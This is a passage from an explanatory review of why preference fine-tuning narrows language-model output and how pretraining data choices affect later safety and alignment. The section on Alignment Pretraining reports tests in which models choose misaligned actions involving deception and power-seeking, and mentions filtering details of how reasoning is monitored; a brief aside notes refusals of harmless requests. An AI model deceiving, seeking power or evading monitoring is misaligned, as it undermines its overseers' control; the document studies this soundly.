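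The standard objective trains the reward model the same way on a 63/37 split whether the minority made a mistake or has different taste. The developer wants the majority's answer every time for a question about arithmetic, but the split itself may be worth keeping for a question about politics or the opening of a story.

### How habits of judgement create reward gaps

Raters respond to an answer's length, tone and familiarity as well as its quality, so equally good answers receive different rewards. If raters judged only whether an answer was acceptable, preference-based fine-tuning would leave the relative probabilities of good answers unchanged.

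*Verbalized Sampling* (2025), a paper by Zhang, Yu and colleagues that also proposes a prompt for recovering variety, concentrates on familiarity. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for ordinary text "typicality bias", and they model it by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = quality(y) + α log π_ref(y)

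The reference model's probability stands in for how typical the text is, and α measures the strength of the bias. With this reward, the optimum becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

The exponent is above 1 whenever α is positive, so training sharpens the reference distribution even among answers of identical quality. If two equally good answers have reference probabilities of 14% and 7%, their ratio stays at 2 to 1 without the bias. With α = 0.1, annotators would choose the more typical answer only 51.7% of the time, but the ratio becomes 4 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 64 to 1 at β = 0.02.

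Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in existing ratings, using pairs of answers that annotators had judged equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. This supports the hypothesis, though perhaps only in part, because probable text is also often clearer and better organised, and a preference for clarity is not a bias. The effect on variety is the same either way, because the formula does not depend on why raters prefer typical answers.

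This sharpening can also occur without human raters. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied a method in which a copy of the model is given one correct answer and then scores the model's other attempts token by token. The copy gives higher scores to attempts that resemble the answer it was given, which is usually a common one. They proved that the optimum can then widen the gap between common and rare correct answers. In a small simulation with 100 possible actions and two equally rewarded regions, self-distillation ended up in a single region at every strength of the KL penalty they tried, while ordinary reinforcement learning with equal rewards and any positive penalty kept both. Both results fit the formula, because the self-distillation score itself included the model's existing tendencies.

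### Whether the KL penalty protects variety

Some researchers prove that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, and others blame it for the collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) give a proof that it prevents collapse in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They trained one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to detect them, so their rewards came from a contest instead of from preferences, but the penalty has the same form. The optimum is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β), and an exponential is always positive, so if the reference model gives every output some probability, the optimum does too. They conclude that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

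GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula, but their conclusion sounds like the opposite. They find that with weak penalties and varied rewards, high-reward answers often do not all have a high probability at the optimum. Collapse would then be the correct solution to the problem developers have set, so better optimisation or more computing power would not prevent it.

Both results hold for the last row in the table. Each of the nine other answers still has a positive probability, as the proof requires, but appears only about once in 22,000 samples. Ordinary language models have this nominal coverage with or without a KL penalty. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest rewards as the penalty's weight approaches zero.

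GX-Chen and colleagues claim somewhat more in their title than their formula supports. They also count equal rewards among the settings that tend to produce a narrow optimum. But when good answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model. In the ten-answer case, it is perfectly even. They mean that training will not correct an existing imbalance. If the reference model gives one correct solution 15 times the probability of another, perfect training preserves that factor of 15, whatever the value of β.

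When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β determines which matters more. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two good regions. One has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference model, and the other has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The two become equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Above that value, the region with the higher reference probability is more likely, and below it, the region with the higher reward is. Balancing another pair would need a different β.

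The negative of the KL divergence in the penalty equals the entropy of the trained model plus the average log-probability of its outputs under the reference model. The entropy term rewards variety, and the log-probability term rewards outputs that were already likely under the reference model. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the penalty because a single coefficient, β, controls both terms. A developer who wants more variety has to raise β, which also pulls the model back towards the reference model's bad outputs. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own coefficient.

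The KL penalty is the only part of this objective that opposes collapse onto the highest-scoring answer, so blaming it for lost variety is a little misleading. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points, with a reward of 1 for a valid path. Adding a KL penalty preserved more variety in the paths but sometimes reduced accuracy. The penalty does protect variety, but developers usually make it too weak, relative to the reward gaps, to protect much.

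The penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL divergence, which averages over the trained model's own outputs. Minimising a reverse KL to some target is often described as "mode-seeking", meaning that the model may settle on one peak of the target and ignore the others. A forward KL averages over the target's outputs instead, so it penalises the model heavily for missing any peak. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning loses diversity because it implicitly minimises a reverse KL.

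*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook, draws a favourable conclusion from the same property. Because a mode-seeking method only has to put probability on some high-reward region, it can move one peak towards the target and leave the rest of the model's knowledge undisturbed. SFT minimises a forward KL, so it has to put probability on everything in its new data and may take it away from old knowledge. The two claims can both be true because they concern different senses of coverage. A model could keep its knowledge of chemistry and French while giving almost the same answer to every request for a poem.

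GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that the direction of the KL divergence matters much in itself. Mode-seeking is easy to demonstrate by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, since one curve cannot cover both peaks without also covering the gap between them. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly will match it under either direction. They also show that replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one changes the optimum to a different family of distributions, which can be just as narrow. If they are right, the shape of the target matters more than the direction, at least for a model that can represent the target.

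### When the model cannot represent the ideal

Large language models choose tokens one at a time, and some distributions are hard to produce that way. Dymetman argues that this difficulty can cause collapse even when every good answer has the same reward. His paper concerns rewards of 1 for valid output and 0 for invalid output, as in RLVR, so it applies to preference training only by analogy.

With such rewards, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model as β shrinks. This is the reference model with all invalid outputs removed and the valid ones scaled up in proportion, which is the ideal selection of the ten-answer case. But suppose that the real model cannot represent this distribution. Training then has to choose among the distributions it can represent, and the difference in objective between two of them is

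(difference in validity) − β × (difference in KL from the reference model)

When β is small, the first term dominates, so a model with 98% validity and very little variety scores higher than one with 93% validity that closely resembles the ideal. Memorising a few outputs is also the easiest way to reach high validity, because the model only has to learn one likely token at each position. To spread probability correctly over all valid outputs, it has to coordinate its choices at every branching point.

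Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are valid. He then trains a model whose last token can depend only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1 it puts 97% on 000 alone. Its effective number of sequences (the exponential of entropy) falls from about 22 before training to about 1 at the smallest β, whereas the filtered model has about 7.

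Other models in the same restricted family come much closer to the filtered model, which Dymetman takes as evidence that the objective is at fault. But the closest one by forward KL produces valid output only 39% of the time, slightly more than the untrained model's 35%. No model in this family can have both consistency and coverage, so the two conflict in this example whatever the objective. The preference objective puts nearly all the weight on consistency.

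The step from three sequences to one needs another explanation. A model that copies each token can divide its probability among 000, 111 and 222 and still produce only valid sequences, and the KL penalty is lower for this than for producing 000 every time. The restricted family therefore contains a better solution than the one training reached, and training probably missed it because the gradient method settled on a poorer one. Dymetman lists imperfect optimisation as a separate difficulty, and describes his account of collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. It is uncertain how far his account applies to large models, since they can easily remember a first token but may fail to represent subtler requirements.

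### Where real training departs from the optimum

The formula for the optimum assumes exact optimisation. Real training updates the model in small steps based on a limited number of samples, and the model may lose variety that the optimum would keep.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the path that training takes when the objective is reward alone, without a KL penalty. They define an answer's advantage as its reward minus the model's current average reward. For a simplified model that picks directly from a list of answers, the log-ratio between answers i and j changes at the rate

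p_i × advantage_i − p_j × advantage_j

Each advantage is multiplied by the answer's current probability, so common answers receive larger updates than rare ones with the same advantage. Suppose two good answers have probabilities of 20% and 10%, both have a reward of 1, and the average reward is 0.7. Both have an advantage of 0.3, but the first receives an update of 0.06 and the second 0.03, so the first becomes even more likely relative to the second. Equal rewards therefore don't preserve variety during training, although they would at the optimum with a penalty.

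Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective. With equal rewards, collapse slows as training proceeds, because the advantage of good answers shrinks towards zero as bad answers disappear. So the amount of variety the model loses depends on how long training continues. With unequal rewards, the pressure towards collapse is stronger and more persistent. A KL penalty opposes this pressure, but developers have to tune it carefully.

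In Wang and colleagues' path-finding task, the variety of the model's answers kept falling even after it had reached 100% accuracy on its training problems. They proved that with rewards of 1 and 0 and no penalty, each step of their basic algorithm amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct outputs. Chance alone can then reduce variety, because an answer missing from one batch loses a little probability and so is more likely to be missing from the next.

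Other departures make real models less concentrated than the formula predicts. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that developers rarely train until the model stops changing, so it usually stays fairly close to its starting point even without an explicit penalty. A model that would put 99.96% of its probability on one answer after unlimited training may put 60% there when the developers stop. The numbers in the table are therefore predictions of the end point of training, and only experiments can establish how close a given model has come to it.

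The formula also treats the reward as correct. A reward model learns from finite data, so it will give slightly different scores to answers that people like equally. If it overrates one of ten equal answers by 0.2, the effect is the same as if annotators had preferred that answer. The model then loses coverage because of an estimation error, without satisfying any group of raters. Separately, if every annotator in the data prefers A to B, the reward gap that best fits the data is infinite, and a finite β no longer holds the optimum near the reference model. In practice, limited training and other forms of regularisation keep the gap finite.

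### Why the reference model has to be broad

The optimum multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on reward, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero under any reward. An answer close to zero can rise, but only if its reward is high enough compared with β. Suppose that one answer earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the reference model gives that answer a probability of one in a million. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises it to about 2%. Reaching 90% would take a β of about 0.06, and the weaker penalty would also magnify the effect of any other differences in reward.

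Developers can keep a stronger penalty when the base model is already good at the task. Dymetman calculates the β at which the optimum is valid 90% of the time. If 10% of the base model's outputs are valid, β has to be about 0.23. If half are valid, β can be 0.45, and if 90% are valid, no change is necessary. With a larger β, the optimum exaggerates small preferences among good answers less. A model with good coverage from pretraining therefore loses less variety when it is later made consistent.

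Sampling creates a more practical obstacle, because RLHF can directly reinforce an answer only if the model produces it during training. An answer with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of appearing at least once in n attempts, which is the same formula as pass@k. In a thousand attempts, that chance is about 63% for p = 1/1,000 but only about 0.1% for p = 1/1,000,000. Lowering β does not help, because the reward has no effect on an answer that never appears. For the same reason, a developer who wants to promote rare good answers with extra reward must first find some.

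These probabilities can change during training. As a model improves at the early steps of a solution, the later steps become easier to reach. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning discovered valid paths absent from the earlier supervised data, and they attribute reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT to this exploration. Developers can also add answers from people or other models. But exploration has to start from something the model sometimes does, and adding answers also supplies coverage.

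*The Coverage Principle* (2025), by Chen, Huang and colleagues, addresses how pretraining provides this starting point. For a chosen N, they measure the share of responses from the distribution that generated the model's data to which the model gives less than 1/N of their true probability. Coverage is good when this share is low. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for methods such as best-of-N sampling to succeed. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

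The average log loss on the next token, the usual measure of success in pretraining, can be about the same for two models with very different coverage. For example, one model might give every good response half its true probability, while another is accurate on 95% of good responses but gives each of the remaining 5% only a millionth of its true probability. Both have an excess loss of about 0.69 in natural logarithms. The first model needs roughly twice as many attempts to find any given response. The second will practically never produce the remaining 5%, and later training on its own samples is unlikely to bring those responses back.

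Chen, Huang and colleagues' main result is more encouraging. They show that next-token prediction tends towards good coverage without explicitly optimizing for it, and that coverage can improve faster than log loss as data increases. Part of the reason is that the loss becomes very large when a model gives almost no probability to text that occurs in the data, which strongly discourages the model from leaving that text out. However, the guarantee is relative to the training distribution. Pretraining can cover the good responses that its corpus makes likely, but the theorem doesn't guarantee coverage of viewpoints, styles or solutions that the corpus hardly contains.

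## Experiments that change the pretraining data

If fine-tuning mostly selects from what pretraining supplies, the choice of corpus matters a great deal. Web text contains abuse, dangerous instructions and falsehoods alongside useful material, and developers commonly filter out some of the harmful text. Filtering makes the base model's outputs cleaner, but it also narrows the corpus, and a model may need examples of bad text to learn to avoid it. Several groups have tested this by pretraining models on different data and comparing how they behave after further training. Their models have at most about 7 billion parameters, since every comparison needs a new pretraining run.

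### Adding toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. The training data for every version included the same text, about 20 billion tokens of C4, a web corpus with most toxic pages filtered out. To this they added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the data. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

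They then tried to make the models less toxic using SFT and DPO on general-purpose data, a prompt with an instruction to be respectful, and steering. Steering means finding a direction in the model's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text, then pushing the activations away from the toxic side while the model writes. The table shows average toxicity on prompts from the ToxiGen dataset, scored from 0 to 100 by an automatic classifier. The loss is the average log loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

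| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan posts made the base model more toxic, but every treatment then left it less toxic than the model with clean data. DPO, the preference-based method, lowered toxicity by 2.5 points in the clean model and by 22 points in the model trained with 4chan posts, and the loss rose by 0.11 in both. The toxic data improved the results of SFT only slightly. But toxicity after DPO began to rise again when 4chan posts made up 20% of the data.

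General ability hardly changed before treatment. Li and colleagues report that a moderate amount of toxic data could improve scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. However, the model was small and trained on very little text, so it had few abilities to lose.

### Why exposure might help

Li and colleagues explain the result by how neural networks store concepts. A network often represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, but it has to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If the direction for toxicity lies close to the direction for informal speech, for example, changing one also changes the other.

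Li and colleagues measure the overlap as entanglement, the largest absolute cosine similarity between a concept's direction and any other concept's direction. One could remove a concept with an entanglement of 0 without disturbing any other, whereas a concept with an entanglement of 1 shares its direction with another. In a toy transformer with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data had unusually high entanglement, which fell towards the average as they added more examples of it. They suggest that filtering makes toxicity a similarly rare feature, with a direction that is poorly separated from others.

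To look for the same effect in Olmo-1B, the researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, to recognise toxic text from the activations of each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data. The difference was small, but the number of heads with very accurate probes also grew, which matters because steering uses only the 30 best heads.

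The steering results fit this explanation only partly. A cleaner direction should cause fewer side effects, yet strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the model with 10% 4chan data and by only 0.28 in the clean model. In a fairer comparison, at a similar loss, the model with toxic data still does clearly better on ToxiGen. Weak steering brought its toxicity down to 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model reached 19.8 only at a loss of 2.88. On a second test, Real Toxicity Prompts, this advantage disappears at the stronger settings, where the model with toxic data scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scored 13.3 at 2.88.

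Unlike steering, DPO changes the model's weights and doesn't use a chosen direction. Its large gain on both tests suggests that the benefit extends beyond steering, but Li and colleagues did not show that cleaner representations caused the gain.

### Filtering, rewriting and explaining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) started from the opposite concern, that later training only suppresses the harmful patterns a model has already learned. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and used the scores to build several corpora for 1.7-billion-parameter models. They then instruction-tuned all the models on data that included refusals of harmful requests. This tuning was SFT, so the study does not test preference-based fine-tuning.

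After instruction tuning, the models complied with almost no harmful requests, whatever their pretraining data. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety but tends to erode it. The share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards was:

- 38.8% with the raw web data
- 43.8% with only the safest text, scored 0
- 33.6% after adding rewritten versions of mildly harmful text, which explain its context and risks
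- 25.1% after also adding dialogues in which someone politely refuses a harmful request
- 20.0% after also adding educational text about why such requests are harmful

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think the model had seen too few unsafe patterns to learn how to respond to them. Every later improvement came from putting the subject matter of the unsafe text back into the training data in a different form.

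A further change was to insert a special warning marker at random positions in unsafe passages during pretraining. When the model later generates text, it compares several continuations at each step and drops the half most likely to lead to the marker. This brought the rate down to about 8%, while adding the marker only during instruction tuning left it at about 30%. Early exposure seems to help, but pretraining also contains far more marked text, so the amount of exposure may explain some or all of the difference.

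None of this reduced general ability much. The average score over nine benchmarks stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%. Maini and colleagues warn that filtering risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, but their filtered model answered 34.6% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for the model trained on raw data. The evidence on unnecessary refusals is less clear. They mention a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction, but found none when they tested 300 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests. This discrepancy matters because a model that refuses harmless requests has lost acceptable answers.

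Filters also remove harmless text. One classifier that Maini and colleagues tried gave a high risk score to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. They rejected that classifier. Their final filter uses the higher of two classifiers' scores, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues kept the data sources fixed and started the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary decoding, the models were often most robust when the interventions came after an initial phase on safe text alone. Starting at 0% worked better when the decoding method steered away from harm, and it also let probes separate safe from harmful examples more cleanly. This agrees quite well with Li and colleagues' results, because a clean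 internal distinction is most useful when a method such as steering acts on it directly.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data can also affect how a model predicts an assistant will act. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes one version of this idea, the persona selection model, in which a language model learns many characters during pretraining and later training selects one of them as the assistant. If most of the pretraining text about AI concerns deceptive machines, the assistant character may start out deceptive.

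Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. Others were trained on unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves either well or badly. In some versions these documents appeared throughout training, and in others they appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which were synthetic.

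All the models then went through SFT on about 2.15 million conversations and DPO on roughly 260,000 preference pairs. In the test, the models chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in a given situation, such as designing a successor. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned one. The prompt for the middle column describes the model as an AI assistant, and the prompt for the last column also describes it as helpful, honest and harmless.

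| Pretraining data | Base model | After SFT and DPO | With the longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 1% | 14% | 9% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 74% | 48% | 43% |

A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered base model had only a weak preference for the aligned action. Training on documents about good behaviour made that preference strong. Most of the effect remained after fine-tuning, with the gap between the two models shrinking from about 36 points to 29. The gap also appeared on 1,503 questions for which Tice and colleagues had generated no matching documents. After fine-tuning, the unfiltered model scored 39% on these questions and the model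 trained on the added documents scored 10%.

Fine-tuning made the models with good examples slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject matter. Their fine-tuning data trained the model to refuse dangerous requests from users, whereas the test covered deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

The results for the model trained on documents about bad behaviour throughout pretraining are harder to explain. Before fine-tuning, it did worst of the models whose added documents were spread throughout, but afterwards it did better than the unfiltered model. This resembles Li and colleagues' result, where bad examples made toxicity easier to remove. But a model given the same kind of documents only at the end of pretraining remained worse than the unfiltered model after fine-tuning. The first model's misalignment had also fallen sharply early in the last stage of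 pretraining, while its data still included documents about misbehaving AI systems, and Tice and colleagues could not find the cause. With one training run per version, these results only weakly support the idea that bad examples help.

The documents about good behaviour reduced the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45% when they appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they came at the end. The largest falls were 11 points each, on basic science questions and physical common sense. The model trained with documents about bad behaviour lost just as much on physical common sense, so the moral content of the documents probably wasn't the cause. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the loss was due to chance.

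The improvement in behaviour should be interpreted cautiously, because the synthetic documents closely resemble the test and stories with admirable AI characters in other settings worked much less well. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, which was not trained on these documents, chose the misaligned action 14% of the time with the short prompt. It differs in many other ways, including a much larger corpus, but its score suggests that ordinary training can reach a similar level on this test.

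Tice and colleagues also left out the reinforcement learning that current reasoning models go through. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), one later study found that the effects of documents about a model's principles could last through reinforcement learning, while another found that such effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning.

### Conditional training

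In an earlier paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared several ways to put preferences into pretraining itself, training models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They wanted to avoid three kinds of output: toxic text, personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the standard style rules. Automatic tools scored the training text for each, so the "preferences" were scores for single passages rather than choices between two answers.

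The most successful method was conditional training. It places a label meaning "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line of code, depending on whether its score passes a threshold. The model learns to predict the text and its labels as usual. To get acceptable output, the user starts the text with the "good" label. The model still trains on all the bad text and can learn facts and grammar from it, but it learns to predict such text only after the "bad" label.

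Bayes' rule shows why this could keep coverage. An ideal model would give each text a probability of

P(text | good) = P(text) × P(good | text) / P(good)

In the case with ten good answers at 7% each and 30% unacceptable output, perfect labels would raise each good answer to 10%. Small differences in score among the good answers would not matter, because all ten would pass the threshold and get the same label. The RLHF objective, by contrast, magnifies such differences when β is small. Conditional training also labels text that the model might never have produced, so its labels are more like the negative examples in the theory of generation than ratings of a model's own answers are.

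Consistency then depends on how accurate the labels are. If the scoring tool wrongly labelled 5% of the unacceptable output as good, about 2% of the ideal model's output would still be unacceptable, and longer training would not fix this.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score, a classifier's estimated probability that a text is toxic, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model averaged 71.4% across eight language-understanding tasks, compared with 72.1% after ordinary pretraining. The gap was larger on programming problems.

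Filtering was competitive with the other methods and gave the best style scores for code, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model's output distribution furthest from that of a more capable model. Korbak and colleagues treat this distance as a sign of lost ability. They kept the number of training tokens fixed, so the filtered model was trained on fewer different documents, repeated more often.

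They also weighted each passage by the exponential of its reward divided by β. In the ideal case, this has the same solution as the RLHF objective, but it reduced toxicity only slightly. For toxicity, β was 1 and the rewards ran from −1 to 0. The best passage therefore counted at most 2.7 times as much as the worst, so a small effect isn't surprising.

Using the labels from the start worked better than adding them late. On personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 when they covered only the second half of training, and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues concluded that preventing bad behavior is easier than training it out later. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because their results with it were not competitive, so the comparison is weak evidence about a well-tuned RLHF pipeline.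 Models trained with the labels were still vulnerable to adversarial prompts, and repeated attempts to find such prompts kept raising the rate of bad output.

Other methods have since built on conditional training. Maini and colleagues' warning marker extends it, and annotation-anchored training (covered in a later section) also uses annotated pretraining text.

### Whether the findings conflict

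Filtering made Maini and colleagues' model less safe but improved Tice and colleagues' model both before and after fine-tuning. The traits they tested probably explain much of this difference. A model needs some information about fraud to recognise a request for help with it, but it can accept a shutdown without having been trained on stories about rebellious machines. Maini and colleagues also measured safety after training that had weakened the model's refusals, while Tice and colleagues tested their models straight after DPO.

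Li and colleagues' findings depend just as much on when one measures toxicity. The model trained on the clean corpus was less toxic before DPO, but the model trained on the corpus with 4chan was less toxic afterward. A developer who tested only base models would have chosen the one that ended up more toxic. Korbak and colleagues ran most of their tests on models without any later fine-tuning, which may partly explain why filtering did well there.

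Li and colleagues compared an unusually clean corpus with one that contained far more abuse than a normal web crawl. Their result suggests that a model can be trained on too little toxic data, but it doesn't establish that developers should leave an ordinary corpus unfiltered, let alone add more abuse to it. They say developers should find the right amount by experiment.

The studies agree fairly well that telling a model what is good or bad about its data usually works better than deleting the bad part. Maini and colleagues found that rewritten text and explanations did more than filtering, and Tice and colleagues found the same for examples of good behaviour. Korbak and colleagues got the best overall balance from labels. Developers therefore don't have to choose between broad data and consistent behaviour at this stage, provided that the model can learn which parts of the data to imitate.

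Filtering still makes sense when the developer wants the model to lack knowledge of a topic altogether. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which strict filtering kept models from learning particular technical topics, and they suggest that details of how people monitor a model's reasoning might also be worth filtering out.

### Whether anyone measured variety

Only one of the four main studies, by Korbak and colleagues, measured the variety of outputs directly. The researchers drew 2,048 samples from each model without a prompt and computed the entropy of the words. Conditional training lowered the entropy, and filtering lowered it less, but the researchers found no collapse.

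Part of that fall may be harmless. Names, addresses and phone numbers are among the most varied strings in a corpus, so a model that stops producing them will use a narrower vocabulary even if it can still produce every acceptable output. Entropy over words also doesn't measure whether the model would give different answers to the same question.

The other studies offer only indirect evidence. Li and colleagues measured loss on web text, which would rise if a model assigned much lower probability to many kinds of ordinary writing. After DPO, this loss rose by the same small amount with and without the toxic data. But a model can predict other people's text well even if its own answers have become uniform. Tice and colleagues' questions have two options and one right answer, so they cannot detect whether a model's answers have become uniform.

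It is therefore still unclear whether a broader corpus, besides making bad behaviour easier to remove, also keeps a model's answers varied during preference-based fine-tuning. This may depend on when in training the answers start to become uniform, which some researchers claim happens in pretraining.

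## Loss of abilities, and mixing pretraining data back in

A broad corpus can also be useful after pretraining. While Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on human preferences, they kept training it on pretraining text to reduce the alignment tax, which is the loss of abilities that GPT-3 already had. They worried that a high tax would lead people to choose more capable, unaligned models.

### The PPO-ptx objective

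InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization, or PPO. The version with pretraining text, called PPO-ptx, maximises the sum of three terms:

E[r(x, y)] − β × E[log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ × E[log π(z)]

- The first term is the average reward for the model's answers, where x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the reward model's score.
- The second is the usual KL penalty, with β = 0.02 and the SFT model, π_SFT, as the reference.
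- The third is the average log-probability that the model gives to z, a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's pretraining data, with γ = 27.8. Maximising this term alone would be ordinary pretraining, and setting γ to 0 gives plain PPO.

The sizes of β and γ are not comparable, because they multiply quantities on different scales. In each step, Ouyang and colleagues computed one gradient from the answers and another from the pretraining text and added the two. They used eight pretraining examples for every answer, which doubled the training time. With only four, the model's loss on pretraining text often kept rising.

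The KL penalty compares the trained model with the reference only on answers to customers' prompts, so it has little direct influence on how the model handles text that customers rarely submit, such as French newspaper articles. The pretraining term applies to every kind of text in the corpus and is equivalent to a forward KL penalty towards the corpus distribution.

### Which abilities came back

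The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense, scored by the percentage of correct answers. Translation scores measure overlap with a human translation (BLEU), and the other scores measure word overlap with the correct answer (F1). "Examples" means the prompt contained a few solved cases.

| Test | GPT-3, no examples | PPO, no examples | PPO-ptx, no examples | GPT-3, examples | PPO, examples | PPO-ptx, examples |
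|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with reasoning) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 42.6 | 34.5 | 41.6 | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Plain PPO lowered every score in the table. Mixing pretraining data back in raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. SQuADv2 recovered fully only when the prompt contained examples, while translation and DROP stayed below GPT-3 with or without them. Plain PPO did beat GPT-3 on RTE, a small test, not in the table, of whether a passage supports a conclusion. Without examples, it scored 70% and GPT-3 scored 56%.

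Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening the KL penalty instead of mixing in pretraining text, using the 1.3-billion-parameter model with GPT-3 as the reference. Even a β of 2, which is 100 times the usual value, did not restore the SQuADv2 and DROP scores, and it reduced the reward sharply. In the same model, a γ of 20 or more restored both scores with little loss of reward. They concluded that the pretraining data itself was critical for keeping these abilities.

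Mixing in pretraining data also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. An automatic judge rated 31% of the small GPT-3's answers as true. Plain PPO raised this to 55%, but with PPO-ptx it was only 30%, so the mix cancelled the whole gain. The 175-billion-parameter model kept most of its gain, with 28% for GPT-3, 76% for PPO and 71% for PPO-ptx. A plausible reason is that web text contains the misconceptions that preference training discourages. Annotators liked the answers of PPO and PPO-ptx about equally, so the problem would not have shown up in their ratings.

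Preference training may not have caused all of the original losses. Ouyang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter model only with SFT, and it scored 35.1 on translation with examples, almost 5 points below GPT-3. That model trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs with no pretraining text, whereas the model PPO started from trained on them for two epochs with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Comparing the SFT and PPO scores therefore doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

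### Whether larger models pay less

Another early study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by Bai, Jones and colleagues, found that the tax depended on model size. Small models got much worse after RLHF, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on language tests without examples in the prompt, and equally well on tests with examples. RLHF also made models that had first been trained on code better at programming, presumably because they had become better at following instructions.

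That explanation would fit the language tests too. If a few examples in the prompt are enough to remove the advantage, RLHF has probably made existing abilities easier to use without adding new ones. Similarly, the earlier *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest interventions did not compromise the performance of large models.

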